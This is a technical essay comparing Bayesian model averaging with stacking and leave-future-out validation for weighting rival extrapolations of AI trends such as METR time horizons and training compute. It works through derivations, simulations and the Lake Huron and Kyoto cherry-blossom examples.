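# Weighting rival extrapolations of AI trends: marginal likelihood compared with validation on later data

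## Two ways to weight competing forecasts

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are often extrapolations, made by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. An extrapolation model is such a curve together with an error distribution, which lets it give probabilities for future values. Several models usually fit the same data about equally well but can disagree by years about what comes next, so an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each one. Statistics has two well-developed methods for this. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability it gave to the data. Stacking uses the mixture of models that would have forecast best on data held out from fitting.

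This treatment suits four kinds of AI series. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Benchmark indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combine a model's results on many tests into one number. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI completes half the time; *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4. Spending covers what companies pay for training runs, chips and data centres. Compute, time horizon and spending grow by multiples, so analysts usually fit curves to their logarithms, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line.

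Curves that fit the time-horizon data about equally well can give very different forecasts. An online reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compares four shapes of curve. One is a straight line, on which the horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months. Another is a quadratic that bends upward, so each doubling takes less time than the last. All four are within about six points of each other on the post's measure of fit. Yet the straight line reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, and for a horizon of 125 years the average dates are July 2032 and December 2029. METR (2026) similarly objected that the results of a published forecast of AI timelines are highly sensitive to how much faster than exponential the horizon will grow, and that there is little data on this.

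Curves that flatten out can also fit past data well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built a model with a plateau whose projections matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and fell below it afterwards. They could test the model only on the data used to fit it, and they urged others to compare the models' forecasts as new data arrived. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were still reporting fast progress. This counts against an early plateau, and stacking and BMA can quantify that kind of judgement.

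### Scoring a forecast

Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the recorded values in order of date and $M_1, \dots, M_K$ the candidate models. Each model has parameters $\theta_k$, which for a straight line are a starting level, a growth rate and the size of the scatter around the line. A prior distribution $p(\theta_k \mid M_k)$ expresses how plausible the different parameter values are before any data. As data come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, and averaging over the posterior gives the model's predictive density for the next value:

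$$p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, M_k) = \int p(y_t \mid \theta_k, y_{1:t-1}, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid y_{1:t-1}, M_k)\, d\theta_k$$

This is the density that the model assigned to a value before that value entered the fit. Its logarithm, taken at the value that occurred, is the log score, and higher is better. Suppose a forecast has a normal (bell-shaped) error distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and misses by $e$. Its log score is then

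$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \log\sigma - \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If a forecast misses by 1, it scores −1.4 with $\sigma = 1$, −2.3 with a vaguer $\sigma = 4$, and −7.5 with an overconfident $\sigma = 0.25$. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the density depends on the units of measurement. A score one point higher means the density is about 2.7 times as high.

Forecasters also maximise their expected log score by reporting the probabilities they believe, so they have no reason to shade them. Geweke and Amisano (2009) point out in *Optimal Prediction Pools* that, up to rescaling, the log score is the only rule with this property that depends solely on the density at the value that occurred.

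### Bayesian model averaging

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to all the data, averaged over its prior:

$$p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) = \int p(y_{1:n} \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k$$

One could estimate it by drawing parameter values at random from the prior, computing the probability of the whole record under each draw, and taking the average. BMA multiplies the result by the prior probability of the model itself, $p(M_k)$, and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

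$$w_k^{\text{BMA}} = \frac{p(M_k)\, p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(M_j)\, p(y_{1:n} \mid M_j)}$$

The combined forecast mixes the models' predictive densities using these weights. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that this is the best possible forecast if the priors are right and one of the candidates generated the data.

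Averaging over the prior favours models that rule out many possible records. A flexible model spreads its probability over more of them, so it assigns less to the one that occurred. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the orbit of Mercury. Early twentieth-century astronomers tried to explain the orbit's irregularities by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law. General relativity allowed hardly any orbit except the observed one, and it has a significantly higher marginal likelihood than those alternatives. For the same reason, averaging over the prior disfavours a quadratic trend when a straight line fits well enough.

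### Stacking and leave-future-out validation

Stacking does without probabilities for the models. The analyst splits the record into folds, each with one part for fitting and another for scoring, and notes the density $p_k^{(i)}$ that model $k$ gave to the held-out part of fold $i$. The stacking weights are those that maximise

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k^{(i)}, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

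The idea dates from 1992, when it applied only to point forecasts. Yao and colleagues later extended it to whole predictive distributions. Geweke and Amisano had already studied the same objective for economic time series, under the name "optimal prediction pool".

Yao and colleagues used leave-one-out validation (LOO), which scores each observation with a model fitted to all the others. This is too easy a test for a trend, because a model that predicts 2023 from data that include 2022 and 2024 only has to fill a gap. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2020), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that LOO therefore overestimates how well a model forecasts. The near-tie between the four curves for METR's data is a LOO result, so it shows that the curves fill gaps about equally well but is weak evidence of how well they forecast.

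Bürkner and colleagues use leave-future-out validation (LFO) instead. It has two settings. The minimum training length $L$ is the number of observations that must be in hand before the first forecast, and the forecast horizon $M$ is the number of steps ahead that each forecast reaches. For every $i$ from $L$ to $n - M$, the analyst fits the model to the first $i$ values only and scores it on the next $M$:

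$$p_k^{(i)} = p(y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{i+M} \mid y_{1:i}, M_k)$$

A record of 15 values with $L = 5$ and $M = 4$ gives seven overlapping folds. The model must be fitted separately to each one, although shortcuts exist for models that are slow to fit.

### The identity that links them

The probability of a whole record is the probability of its first value, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

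$$p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) = p(y_1 \mid M_k)\, p(y_2 \mid y_1, M_k) \cdots p(y_n \mid y_{1:n-1}, M_k)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, M_k)$$

Each term on the right is the log score of a forecast one step ahead. The term for $t = 1$ depends only on the prior. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the total log score of a model that forecasts each value in turn, beginning with the first. In the notation of LFO, it is the sum of the log scores with $L = 0$ and $M = 1$. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces the use of this result back at least to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984.

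Yao and colleagues cite an earlier view that BMA weights reflect fit to the data and not predictive accuracy. The identity makes this contrast seem too sharp, since BMA also scores forecasts of later data. But Fong and Holmes (2019) note in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the identity holds for the observations in any order. An analyst could "forecast" each year from the years after it and get the same total, so the marginal likelihood has no direction in time, even though it can be read as a forecasting record.

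### Where the methods part

BMA weights a model partly by the forecasts it makes before it is fitted to any data, and those depend on the prior. Yao and colleagues give a simple case in which a parameter has a normal prior with centre 0 and scale 10, and the data put it somewhere between −1 and 1. Widening the prior to a scale of 100 barely changes the model's later forecasts, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly ten. Such priors are common. For example, Ge and colleagues gave all the parameters of their sigmoid and exponential models a prior with scale 10, which they call weakly informative. BMA weights for a straight line and a quadratic would depend partly on the width of the prior on the acceleration term, and few analysts have a firm view on how wide that should be.

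Fong and Holmes measured the effect of the prior by fitting a constant, a straight line and a quadratic to 100 data points generated from a straight line with known noise. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope and curvature, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.8, −156.3 and −157.8, respectively. If the three models have equal prior probabilities, the straight line gets a BMA weight of about 77%. With a prior variance of 10,000, the log marginal likelihoods were −158.8, −160.8 and −166.9. The straight line's weight then drops to 12%, and the constant gets nearly all the rest. When Fong and Holmes used part of the data for training before scoring began, the straight line came first under every prior they tried.

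Setting $L$ above zero has the same purpose. It matters most for short records, such as those for AI. Ge and colleagues had 15 frontier models to work with, so the first five forecasts make up a third of the terms in the marginal likelihood.

There is a case for keeping the early terms when the prior is a hypothesis, as with Mercury's orbit, because a model that got the first values right deserves credit. Lotfi and colleagues defend the marginal likelihood for this reason as a test of prior hypotheses, but they find it poorly suited to predicting which model will do best after training. Their partial remedy, a conditional marginal likelihood, scores the later data given an initial portion. Eklund and Karlsson (2007), in *Forecast Combination and Model Averaging Using Predictive Measures*, similarly replaced the marginal likelihood in the BMA formula with a predictive likelihood. An analyst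 who distrusts the prior can thus drop the early forecasts without switching to stacking.

The two methods also differ in forecast horizon. BMA scores forecasts one step ahead, and one step in METR's record is the time until the next leading model. Among the models that Ge and colleagues list for 2025, releases were between one and about three and a half months apart, whereas disputes about AI trends concern forecasts years ahead. In *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, Gerard and Nimark found with Australian data on growth, inflation and interest rates that one model earned the most weight at short horizons and a different one at longer horizons, so a model that forecasts well one step ahead may not forecast well further out.

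LFO lets the analyst choose $M$, but a larger $M$ does not by itself solve the problem. By the same chain rule as before, the joint density of four future values is the product of four one-step densities, each conditioned on the values before it. If the analyst adds up these block scores for each model separately, the result is the old one-step scores, with most of them counted four times. To test a forecast four steps out, the analyst has to score the fourth value alone, using the density it was given before the model was fitted to the three values in between.

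Last, BMA adds up scores model by model, while stacking scores the mixture. Suppose that models A and B have each made ten forecasts. Six times A gave the outcome a density of 0.4 and B gave it 0.1, and four times it was the other way round. The ratio of the two products is $4^6 / 4^4 = 16$, so with equal prior probabilities BMA gives A a weight of 94%. Stacking maximises

$$6\log(0.1 + 0.3w) + 4\log(0.4 - 0.3w)$$

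over the weight $w$ of model A, and the maximum is at $w = 2/3$. Now let the record grow to 100 forecasts in the same proportions. The BMA odds rise to about a trillion to one, and the stacking weight stays at two thirds. The mixture has the better record, too: the typical (geometric mean) density it gave to the outcomes is 0.255, against 0.230 for A alone.

Geweke and Amisano show that stacking gives B no weight in a pair with A if and only if the ratio of B's density to A's, averaged over the forecasts, is 1 or less. In the example the average is 1.75, because B's density was four times A's on the occasions when A did badly. A model can therefore lose the overall comparison and still receive weight, and Geweke and Amisano found several such models in their pools for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index.

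### When none of the models is true

Whether odds of a trillion to one are sensible depends on which models are candidates. Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true process is one of the candidate models, although nobody knows which. A problem is M-open if the true process is not a candidate and nobody can write it down. An intermediate class, M-complete, covers true models that exist but are too unwieldy to use. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve "M-open" for problems in which one cannot even conceive of a true model.

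BMA suits the M-closed case, where one of the candidate models is true. Its weights are then the probabilities that each model is true, and they should concentrate on one. They also concentrate on one in an M-open problem, where no candidate is true. Yao and colleagues explain that, with enough data, BMA puts all its weight on the candidate closest to the true process, measured by the average shortfall in log score. That candidate may be only slightly better than the next, and wrong in ways that the next would have corrected. Stacking doesn't need a true model among the candidates. Geweke and Amisano show that if there is one, stacking gives it all the weight in the long run, as BMA does.

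AI trends look M-open. Nobody believes that an equation with three or four parameters produces the world's spending on chips, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale summarises many decisions by companies, investors and engineers. This favours stacking in principle, but stacking assumes that the average score over the folds is a good guide to the score on future values. Le and Clarke prove this for M-complete problems with independent observations. Geweke and Amisano derive their long-run results for series whose averages settle down over time. A trend that changes course satisfies neither condition.

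### What a structural break does

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, and the period between two breaks is a regime. After a break in level, the series runs parallel to its old path, so a forecast made before the break stays wrong by the same factor, whereas after a break in slope the error grows with the forecast horizon.

Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several AI metrics that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. It cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of the time horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. After two years, forecasts based on those two rates differ by a factor of 11.

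BMA assumes that one candidate produced the entire record. If every candidate has a single growth rate throughout, a break in slope makes them all false, so the problem becomes M-open. Adding a candidate that allows for breaks can fix this if it describes them roughly correctly. Stacking does not need BMA's assumption, but it does need the held-out periods to resemble the future. If every fold lies before the break, stacking selects the best weights for a regime that has ended.

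Nor does either formula discount old forecasts. Go back to models A and B, and let the six forecasts that favoured A come first and the four that favoured B come after a break. The sums are the same as before, so A keeps 94% of the weight under BMA and two thirds under stacking, although B was better every time in the new regime. A long history makes the inertia worse, and worse for BMA. After 60 forecasts in A's favour, B would need 60 in its own favour to draw level under BMA, whereas stacking would begin to give B some weight after 15. (Real models also refit as data arrive, which would soften these figures.)

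Breaks are also an old argument for combining forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, that a mixture of models that adapt at different speeds is less exposed to a break than any single model. They also report that equal weights have been hard to beat. Equal weights need no estimation, so they aren't affected by noise from a small number of folds or by evidence from a regime that is over. Any other weighting scheme for AI trends should be shown to improve on equal weights.

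Stacking on long horizons is also slow to respond to a break in the trend. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Two-year forecasts that used any data from after that date could not be checked until mid-September 2026, so in early December 2026 the starting dates of those that can be checked span less than three months. Three-month forecasts have about two years of starting dates, but over three months, threefold and tenfold annual growth differ by a factor of only about 1.35, which the scatter between AI models can easily hide.

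## Simulations where the true process is known

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the process that generates the data and can score forecasts against as many fresh observations as needed. Yao and colleagues used simulations to compare stacking with BMA, both when the candidate models included the true process and when they did not. The process never changes within a simulation, so these experiments show how the two kinds of weights behave without a structural break.

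### A truth between two candidates

In the first experiment the data are independent draws from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). They have no parameters to fit, so any difference between the methods comes from the weighting.

If the candidates have equal prior probabilities, the BMA weight of the one with mean $\mu_k$ is

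$$w_k^{\text{BMA}} = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \mu_k)^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{8}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \mu_j)^2\right)}$$

Only N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) stay in contention for long. Dividing one weight by the other gives odds of $\exp(n(3.5 - \bar{y}))$ in favour of N(3, 1), where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the observations. That average settles at 3.4, which is closer to 3 than to 4, so the weight of N(3, 1) tends to one. If the average is exactly 3.4, the odds are 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations, about 150 to 1 after 50 and nearly 500 million to 1 after 200. (Yao and colleagues also give a formula for the average weights. It leaves out the denominator, which varies with the data too, so it identifies the right winner but not the right speed.)

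Even in fairly long records, which candidate gets more weight depends partly on luck. With 200 observations, the average is above 3.5 in about 8% of samples, and BMA then gives more weight to N(4, 1), the worse candidate. In about 4% of samples, it gives N(4, 1) more than 99% of the weight.

Stacking produces a mixture instead. The density under N(4, 1) divided by the density under N(3, 1) averages about 1.5 here, and under Geweke and Amisano's rule the weaker model gets some weight whenever this average is above 1. With unlimited data, the stacking weights are about 62% for N(3, 1) and 38% for N(4, 1). The mixture has a mean of 3.38 and is slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Its expected log score per observation is about 0.01 below that of the true distribution, compared with 0.08 below for N(3, 1) alone.

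Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment 500 times with samples of 3 to 200 observations. Stacking had the higher log score on fresh data except in extremely small samples. They also tried an older form of stacking, which chooses weights by the error of the point forecast. This older form scores a mixture of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) the same as a mixture of N(1, 1) and N(8, 1) if both average 3.4, although the second gives very little probability to values near 3.4. Anyone who wants probabilities for future values therefore has to score the whole distribution.

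### Duplicate candidates

Analysts often list several versions of one idea, such as an exponential with two or three different error distributions. BMA with equal prior probabilities counts each version separately. To see how much this matters, Yao and colleagues fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4, 1) to the list.

Suppose again that the average is exactly 3.4. With one copy of each candidate, BMA gives N(3, 1) a weight of 82% and N(4, 1) a weight of 18%. Adding a second copy of N(4, 1) raises the combined weight of the two copies to 31%, and five copies together get 53%. In the simulations, BMA's forecasts got worse as copies were added, while stacking's hardly changed, because stacking searches over the possible mixtures and a copy adds no new ones.

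Equal weighting has the same weakness as BMA, since every copy of a curve gets another full share of the weight. Dividing one share among all versions of an idea fixes this in both methods, but someone has to decide which curves are versions of the same idea. This is often unclear for growth curves. For example, a logistic curve (S-shaped, with a ceiling) is practically an exponential until it nears its ceiling.

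### Fifteen predictors

The next experiments use regressions to forecast an outcome from 15 input variables, or predictors. All 15 have some effect, and together they account for four fifths of the outcome's variance. Yao and colleagues ran 100 repetitions at each of several sample sizes from 5 to 200.

In the M-open version, each of the 15 candidates uses a single predictor, so none matches the true process. Stacking forecast best at almost every sample size. BMA beat selecting a single model at small sample sizes, but this advantage disappeared as its weights concentrated on one candidate.

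In the M-closed version, the first candidate uses the first predictor, the second uses the first two, and so on up to the fifteenth, which is the true model. In large samples almost every method found the full model except BMA and selection by marginal likelihood, which did much worse, even though BMA should do well in this setting. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors. BMA gives the best forecasts on average over coefficients drawn from the prior, but the prior on each coefficient had a scale of 10, while the true coefficients were typically about 0.5 in size. Each extra predictor therefore lowered a model's marginal likelihood far more than it would have under a realistic prior.

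With enough data, BMA would still find the true model, but 200 observations were not enough, and the study that fitted sigmoids to METR's data had 15. To be safe on a short record, BMA needs reasonable priors as well as the true process among its candidates.

The M-open regression also shows a general limit of averaging. The effects of the predictors add up, and no mixture of single-predictor forecasts can reproduce their sum. In Le and Clarke's example with two unrelated predictors, stacking with weights that must sum to one gives each model a half, so the combined point forecast is half the size it should be. Le and Clarke let the weights sum to more than one, but this works only for point forecasts, because a mixture of probability distributions needs weights that sum to one.

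Where possible, Yao and colleagues prefer to fit one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. This is easy for some growth curves. For example, a quadratic contains the straight line, so the analyst can fit only the quadratic, with a prior that keeps its acceleration close to zero unless the data show otherwise.

### The prior on acceleration

The tenfold penalty in Yao and colleagues' example of a widened prior follows from an approximation given by Lotfi and colleagues:

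$$p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) \approx p(y_{1:n} \mid \hat{\theta}_k, M_k) \times \frac{\text{width of the posterior}}{\text{width of the prior}}$$

The first factor is the fit at the best parameter values $\hat{\theta}_k$. The second, called the Occam factor, is roughly the share of the prior's range that remains plausible given the data. If the prior is already much wider than the posterior, making it ten times as wide cuts the marginal likelihood to a tenth but leaves the fit and the posterior unchanged. The model's forecasts stay the same because they come from the posterior.

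For a growth curve this matters most for the acceleration term, which is the only difference between a quadratic and a straight line. Suppose that a time horizon grows by some number of doublings a year, and that acceleration is the yearly change in that number. Let the data alone put the acceleration at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.2. The prior is normal and centred on zero, the two curves have equal prior probabilities, and they share the same priors on everything else. The results are then:

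| Scale of the prior on acceleration | Estimated acceleration after fitting | BMA weight of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 3% |

The quadratic makes nearly the same forecasts in the last two rows, but its weight differs by a factor of eight. Few people would defend a scale of 50, under which it would be unremarkable for growth to speed up by 50 doublings a year within one year. But a scale that wide can easily arise by accident. If an analyst switches from years to months and keeps the same numerical scale, the prior on acceleration becomes 144 times as wide, because acceleration involves time squared. The odds of the quadratic against the line then fall by about the same factor.

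Fong and Holmes's experiment with constant, linear and quadratic models agrees with the approximation. Raising the prior scale from 1 to 100 cut the odds of the quadratic model against the linear one about a hundredfold. When the models were trained on half the data, the linear model led by 0.4 in log score under both priors.

Stacking benefits in the same way, because it scores models that have already seen data. But in LFO with a minimum training length of five, the first fold fits a quadratic's four parameters to five observations, so a tight prior on acceleration can still change that fold's forecast considerably.

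### The case for the marginal likelihood

One argument for the marginal likelihood is that BMA is optimal when the priors are right and one of the candidates is true. Fong and Holmes add another, which does not need a true candidate. Let $S(p)$ be the average log score per held-out observation over every possible way of holding out $p$ of the $n$ observations. They prove that

$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid M_k) = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S(p)$$

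The case of two observations shows why. $S(1)$ is the average of $\log p(y_1 \mid y_2)$ and $\log p(y_2 \mid y_1)$, and $S(2)$ is the average of $\log p(y_1)$ and $\log p(y_2)$. Their sum is the average of two expressions for $\log p(y_1, y_2)$, one for each order of the observations.

LOO uses only $S(1)$. For a record of 15 values, the marginal likelihood covers all 32,767 possible held-out sets, most of which leave far less data for fitting, so a model that overfits small samples scores lower. Fong and Holmes also prove that, when the order of the data carries no information, the log score is the only rule whose running total is the same in every order. On this view, the marginal likelihood is a more thorough form of cross-validation than LOO, and its preference for simple models comes from testing models after fitting them to little data.

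But the sum gives every hold-out size the same weight, even $S(n)$, which uses no training data. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available data. They suggest training on a tenth or a half of the data before scoring begins. A tenth of a 15-model record is one or two models, too few to fit even a straight line with scatter, so for AI trends the training share would have to be closer to a half.

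### Leaving out the early forecasts

Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the early terms reverse the ranking. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves of nine frequencies, and compared the true nine-frequency model with one that had only three. Both models had a prior of scale 1 on the size of every wave, although the waves in the true curve became much smaller as the frequency rose.

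The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the true one, which gives odds of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the wrong model. The true model fitted the curve much better, and its forecasts were better after about 50 points. But its early forecasts were so poor that the marginal likelihood would have favoured the simpler model until there were 297 points.

Lotfi and colleagues then scored only the last points, given the first 85. This conditional marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the true model and 11.45 for the simpler one. A prior in which the expected size of the waves fell with frequency, as it did in the true curve, also solved the problem. With that prior, the nine-frequency model forecast well from the start and had the higher marginal likelihood.

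Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, shows that the conditional version, which leaves out the early forecasts, can also prefer the worse model when data are scarce. It adds up the scores of all forecasts made after the starting point, so a model that has only recently become the best may still have the lower total. This happens when the models whose priors suit the early data are also further from the truth. A later starting point reduces the problem but leaves fewer forecasts to score.

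### Too few observations per parameter

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (Zulj, Jin and Magnusson, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of linear regressions, stacked point forecasts eventually do as well as forecasts using the best possible fixed weights as the sample grows, even if no candidate is true. Stacking is less reliable in small samples. Yao and colleagues compared LOO's estimates of the log score with actual scores on fresh data. They found that with fewer than five observations per parameter, the estimates were poor and the stacking weights based on them were unstable.

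Part of the error came from a shortcut that avoids refitting the model for each observation. Analysts don't need the shortcut for growth curves, which are quick to refit, but a small sample still gives noisy scores.

Five observations per parameter is a demanding standard for AI trends. A straight line has three parameters, so it needs 15 observations, and a quadratic needs 20. A line with one change of slope adds a second growth rate and a break date to the straight line's parameters, so it needs 25. A record of 15 frontier models is therefore just long enough for the straight line and too short for either curve that could describe an acceleration. LFO needs even more data, because its early folds fit each curve to only part of the record.

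The earlier example of models A and B shows how noisy stacking weights can be. Six of the ten forecasts favoured A, which gave A a weight of two thirds. Seven would have given it 83%, and eight would have given it 100%. If A does better 60% of the time in the long run and the forecasts are independent, about one in six sets of ten forecasts would give B no weight.

BMA weights are no more stable on such a record. BMA gives A 94% of the weight when six forecasts favour A, 50% when five do and 6% when four do. About one record in six would give B, the weaker model, at least 94% of the weight. Small samples are therefore a reason to distrust both kinds of estimated weights and to favour equal weights.

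Yao and colleagues suggest two ways to make the weights more stable. One is to put a prior on the stacking weights, which keeps them from moving far on little evidence. The other, Pseudo-BMA+, replaces the marginal likelihood in the BMA formula with the product of the LOO densities. It then recalculates the weights many times, randomly varying how much each observation counts, and averages the results. Pseudo-BMA+ did better than ordinary BMA in the M-open simulations but not as well as stacking.

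### Candidates written by a language model

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison on real data with candidates written by a language model. They asked Qwen2.5 Coder 32B to write 250 statistical programs for each of three tasks, given only a description in words. The tasks were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. A program written this way is unlikely to be the true process, so the problem is M-open.

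BMA put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single program in every task. The stacking method included a penalty for departing from the BMA weights, but it still spread the weight over two or three programs:

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out log score, BMA | Held-out log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 100% | 76%, 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 100% | 59%, 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
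| Wildfires | 99.8% | 67%, 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

For hurricanes, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that BMA chose. Even so, the held-out scores differed by at most 0.025. Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents uncertainty about models better without making predictions worse.

The flood result suggests some caution about the first half of that conclusion, because weights spread over several candidates do not always mean that the forecasts are diverse. Stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program, yet the scores agree to three decimal places, so the two programs almost certainly made nearly the same predictions for the test counties. Bhide and colleagues removed programs with identical code, but differently written programs can describe the same model.

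The experiment therefore confirms that BMA weights concentrate with as few as 20 observations, but it found no resulting loss of accuracy. With 10 test counties per task, it could have missed a modest loss.

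## Lake Huron and Kyoto cherry blossoms: scoring forecasts in time order

With real data, nobody can draw new observations from the true process, so forecasts have to be tested on the later part of an existing record. Bürkner and colleagues demonstrated leave-future-out validation (LFO) on the yearly water level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972 and the date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto for 827 of the years between 812 and 2015.

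### Forecasting the lake year by year

Lake Huron's level changes slowly, so a high year usually follows another high year. Bürkner and colleagues fitted an autoregressive model, which predicts each year's level from the levels of the four years before it. They set the minimum training length $L$ at 20 years and the forecast horizon $M$ at one year. The steps are then:

1. Fit the model to the first 20 levels, for 1875 to 1894.
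2. Find the density that it gives to the level in 1895, and take the logarithm.
3. Add 1895 to the data, refit the model and score its forecast for 1896.
4. Go on in this way up to 1972, and add up the 78 log scores.

The total was −93.5. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) uses one-step forecasts of this kind to set stacking weights. For the final forecast, the analyst refits every model to the whole record, so the weights come from versions of the models fitted to less data.

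### Why leave-one-out validation flatters a trend

Leave-one-out validation (LOO) gave the same lake model a score of −88.9, which is 4.6 points higher. The difference is about 0.06 a year, as if each observed level were 6% more probable. LOO predicts the level in 1900 using parameters estimated from data that include 1901 to 1972.

A curve fitted to dates benefits more directly, because later points pin it down on the far side of the gap. The benefit is greatest for flexible curves. Suppose that the true trend is a straight line with independent scatter of known size, and that an analyst fits both a line and a quadratic to 15 evenly spaced points. The typical error of a prediction, as a multiple of the scatter, is then:

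| Curve | Filling a gap in the middle | Forecasting four steps past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Quadratic | 1.09 | 2.01 |

The quadratic is nearly as good as the line at predicting a left-out point, but much worse at forecasting. Its expected log score under leave-one-out (LOO), averaged over all 15 points, is only 0.04 below the line's. For forecasts four steps ahead, it is 0.50 below. LOO therefore ranks the two curves correctly but shows a difference less than a tenth as large as the one in forecasting.

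A contributor to the online discussion *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models* guessed that LOO and LFO usually rank models in the same order, with LOO showing smaller differences when the models differ in how they describe change over time. This hardly matters for picking the best model, but it does affect weights, which depend on the size of the differences.

Bürkner and colleagues also checked LOO in simulations with 200 observations and a minimum training length of 25. They generated data from a constant, a straight line and a quadratic, each with and without autocorrelated errors, and ran 100 trials of each. LOO overestimated the accuracy of one-step forecasts for every process except the constant without autocorrelated errors, and especially for those with a trend.

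*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that, for squared errors, LOO is also biased when models predict from earlier values. An unexpectedly high lake level in 1900, for example, raises the levels of the next few years. LOO uses those years to estimate the parameters for its prediction of 1900, so the prediction is correlated with the 1900 error, when the two should be independent. The bias shrinks as the record grows, but it can differ between models and so change which one ranks first. In Lusompa's example, the prediction of the last observation avoids the bias because no later data exist. Every one-step forecast in LFO avoids it too, because it uses only earlier data. LOO also avoids the bias for a curve that depends only on the date and has independent errors, although it still lets the curve fill gaps using later data.

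### Reweighting an old fit

Exact LFO needs 78 fits for Lake Huron and 727 for Kyoto. For Kyoto, Bürkner and colleagues fitted a flexible smooth curve to the dates and used a minimum training length of 100 years. Fitting a Bayesian model usually means drawing thousands of parameter values from its posterior, which can take minutes or hours for a complicated model. Bürkner and colleagues therefore reuse draws from earlier fits for as long as they can.

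Let $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(S)}$ be draws from the posterior given the first $i^\star$ observations. When more data arrive, some of these draws turn out to have predicted them better than others. Each draw gets a raw weight equal to the density it gave to everything observed since the last fit:

$$r_i^{(s)} = \prod_{j=i^\star+1}^{i} p(y_j \mid y_{1:j-1}, \theta^{(s)})$$

A weighted average over the draws then approximates the forecast that a new fit would give:

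$$p(y_{i+1} \mid y_{1:i}) \approx \frac{\sum_{s} w_i^{(s)}\, p(y_{i+1} \mid y_{1:i}, \theta^{(s)})}{\sum_{s} w_i^{(s)}}$$

This is importance sampling. The weights $w_i^{(s)}$ are smoothed by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest raw weights and replacing those with values from the fitted distribution. Smoothing is necessary because a few draws come to dominate the average as data accumulate. The distribution's shape parameter, $k$, measures how strongly they dominate. Once $k$ exceeds 0.7, the approximation is unreliable, so the analyst refits the model to all the data so far and continues with the new draws.

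| | Lake Huron | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| One-year forecasts | 78 | 727 |
| Refits with the shortcut | 3 | 6 |
| LFO score, exact | −93.5 | −2345.7 |
| LFO score, shortcut | −93.6 | −2344.9 |
| LOO score | −88.9 | −2340.3 |
| Four-year LFO score, exact | −411.4 | −9348.3 |
| Four-year LFO score, shortcut | −412.8 | −9345.5 |

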